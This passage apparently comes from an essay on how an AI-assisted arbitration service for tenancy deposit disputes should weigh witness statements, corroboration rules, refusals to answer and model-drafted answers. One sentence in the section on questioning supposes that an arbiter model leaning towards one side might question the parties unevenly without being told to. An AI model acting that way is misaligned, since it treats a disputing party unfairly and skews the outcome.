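If the second witness has a 0.8 probability of copying the first, their testimony adds almost nothing. If the tenant's sister says the landlord called the flat clean, but knows this only from the tenant, she is repeating the tenant's account. A message the tenant sent her on the day of the landlord's remark would be stronger evidence, because it would show that the tenant told the same story before the quarrel began.

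Witness statements are also weaker evidence when a party chooses the witnesses. Suppose five independent people saw the flat and the tenant files statements from two who support her. At least two of the five would support her claim 91% of the time if it is true and 26% of the time if it is false, so the likelihood ratio is about 3.5 instead of 9. The arbiter should therefore ask who else was there. If one more independent witness was present and doesn't confirm the claim, the ratio for that is 0.4/0.8, or 0.5, which counts against her.

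### Rules that require corroboration

Some legal systems have refused to act on one person's word alone. Courts in medieval continental Europe generally needed two eyewitnesses or a confession to convict someone of a serious crime. The historian John Langbein argues that this standard was so hard to meet that it led courts to torture suspects for confessions. The US Constitution still requires two witnesses to the same overt act, or a confession in open court, for a treason conviction.

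Legislatures have since abolished many corroboration rules. Scotland dropped its requirement for civil cases in 1988 but keeps it for criminal cases. In 1994 the UK Parliament stopped requiring judges in England and Wales to warn juries about convicting on the uncorroborated word of an accomplice or of a complainant in a sexual case. Many American states repealed similar requirements for rape. Critics objected that these rules treated women as unreliable witnesses and defeated true accusations about events that usually have no other witness.

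The arithmetic supports the second objection. If a single witness makes a claim 75% likely to be true, a corroboration rule rejects 75 true claims for every 25 false ones it stops. The rule is therefore poorly suited to ordinary civil cases, where a claim succeeds if it is more likely true than not.

The case for the rule is stronger when the only witness is a party who would say the same thing whether or not it was true. The rule then leaves the decision to the burden of proof. If the landlord bears that burden on cleaning, he gets 50 euros for the oven, which the tenant concedes. If the tenant instead had to prove that the rest of the flat was clean, she would lose the other 150 euros even if it was spotless.

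A service could require corroboration only for events that normally leave a record. If the landlord says he paid for repairs, or the tenant says she reported a leak, they should be able to support the claim. Indirect support should also count. For example, nobody else heard the tenant admit to the scratch, but the report she signed and the dated photographs are enough to show that it appeared during the lease.

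Knowing the rule would also encourage people to write things down. The tenant could text the landlord on the day, "Thanks for confirming it's clean apart from the oven." But landlords who have been through several disputes are more likely to know the rule than a tenant in her first dispute, so the service would need to tell people about it when they sign the lease.

### Refusals, coaching and fluency

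How much a refusal should count depends on how often honest parties would refuse. If 40% of landlords with old varnish would decline to give the date, and 5% of those with recent varnish would, a refusal has a likelihood ratio of 8 in favour of old varnish. The tenant's failure to give the date would mean nothing, because she has no reason to know it. A party who missed the question can also appear to be refusing, so the service should confirm that the party received and understood the question.

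The number of questions matters too. If the arbiter asks the tenant ten questions and the landlord two, the tenant has far more chances to contradict herself. A model that already leans towards one side might question the parties unevenly without being told to. A standard list of questions would also help with this.

Many parties will have a model draft their answers. The model can check each new answer against earlier ones and remove contradictions, which makes internal consistency weaker evidence of truth. Questions that point to records whose dates the model can't change, such as an invoice or a message on the other party's phone, should remain useful even when both sides use a model. Live spoken questions would make coaching harder, but would disadvantage people who are nervous or speaking a second language.

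No published experiment seems to have measured whether fluent parties also do better under questioning. Questions could reduce a fluent party's advantage by prompting a tenant who writes badly to mention the leak. They could also increase it, since every extra round gives the better writer another chance to persuade. A researcher could test this by running Suttle and Lillis's experiment with disputed facts, once with filings alone and once with a round of questions, and comparing how often the stronger advocate wins.
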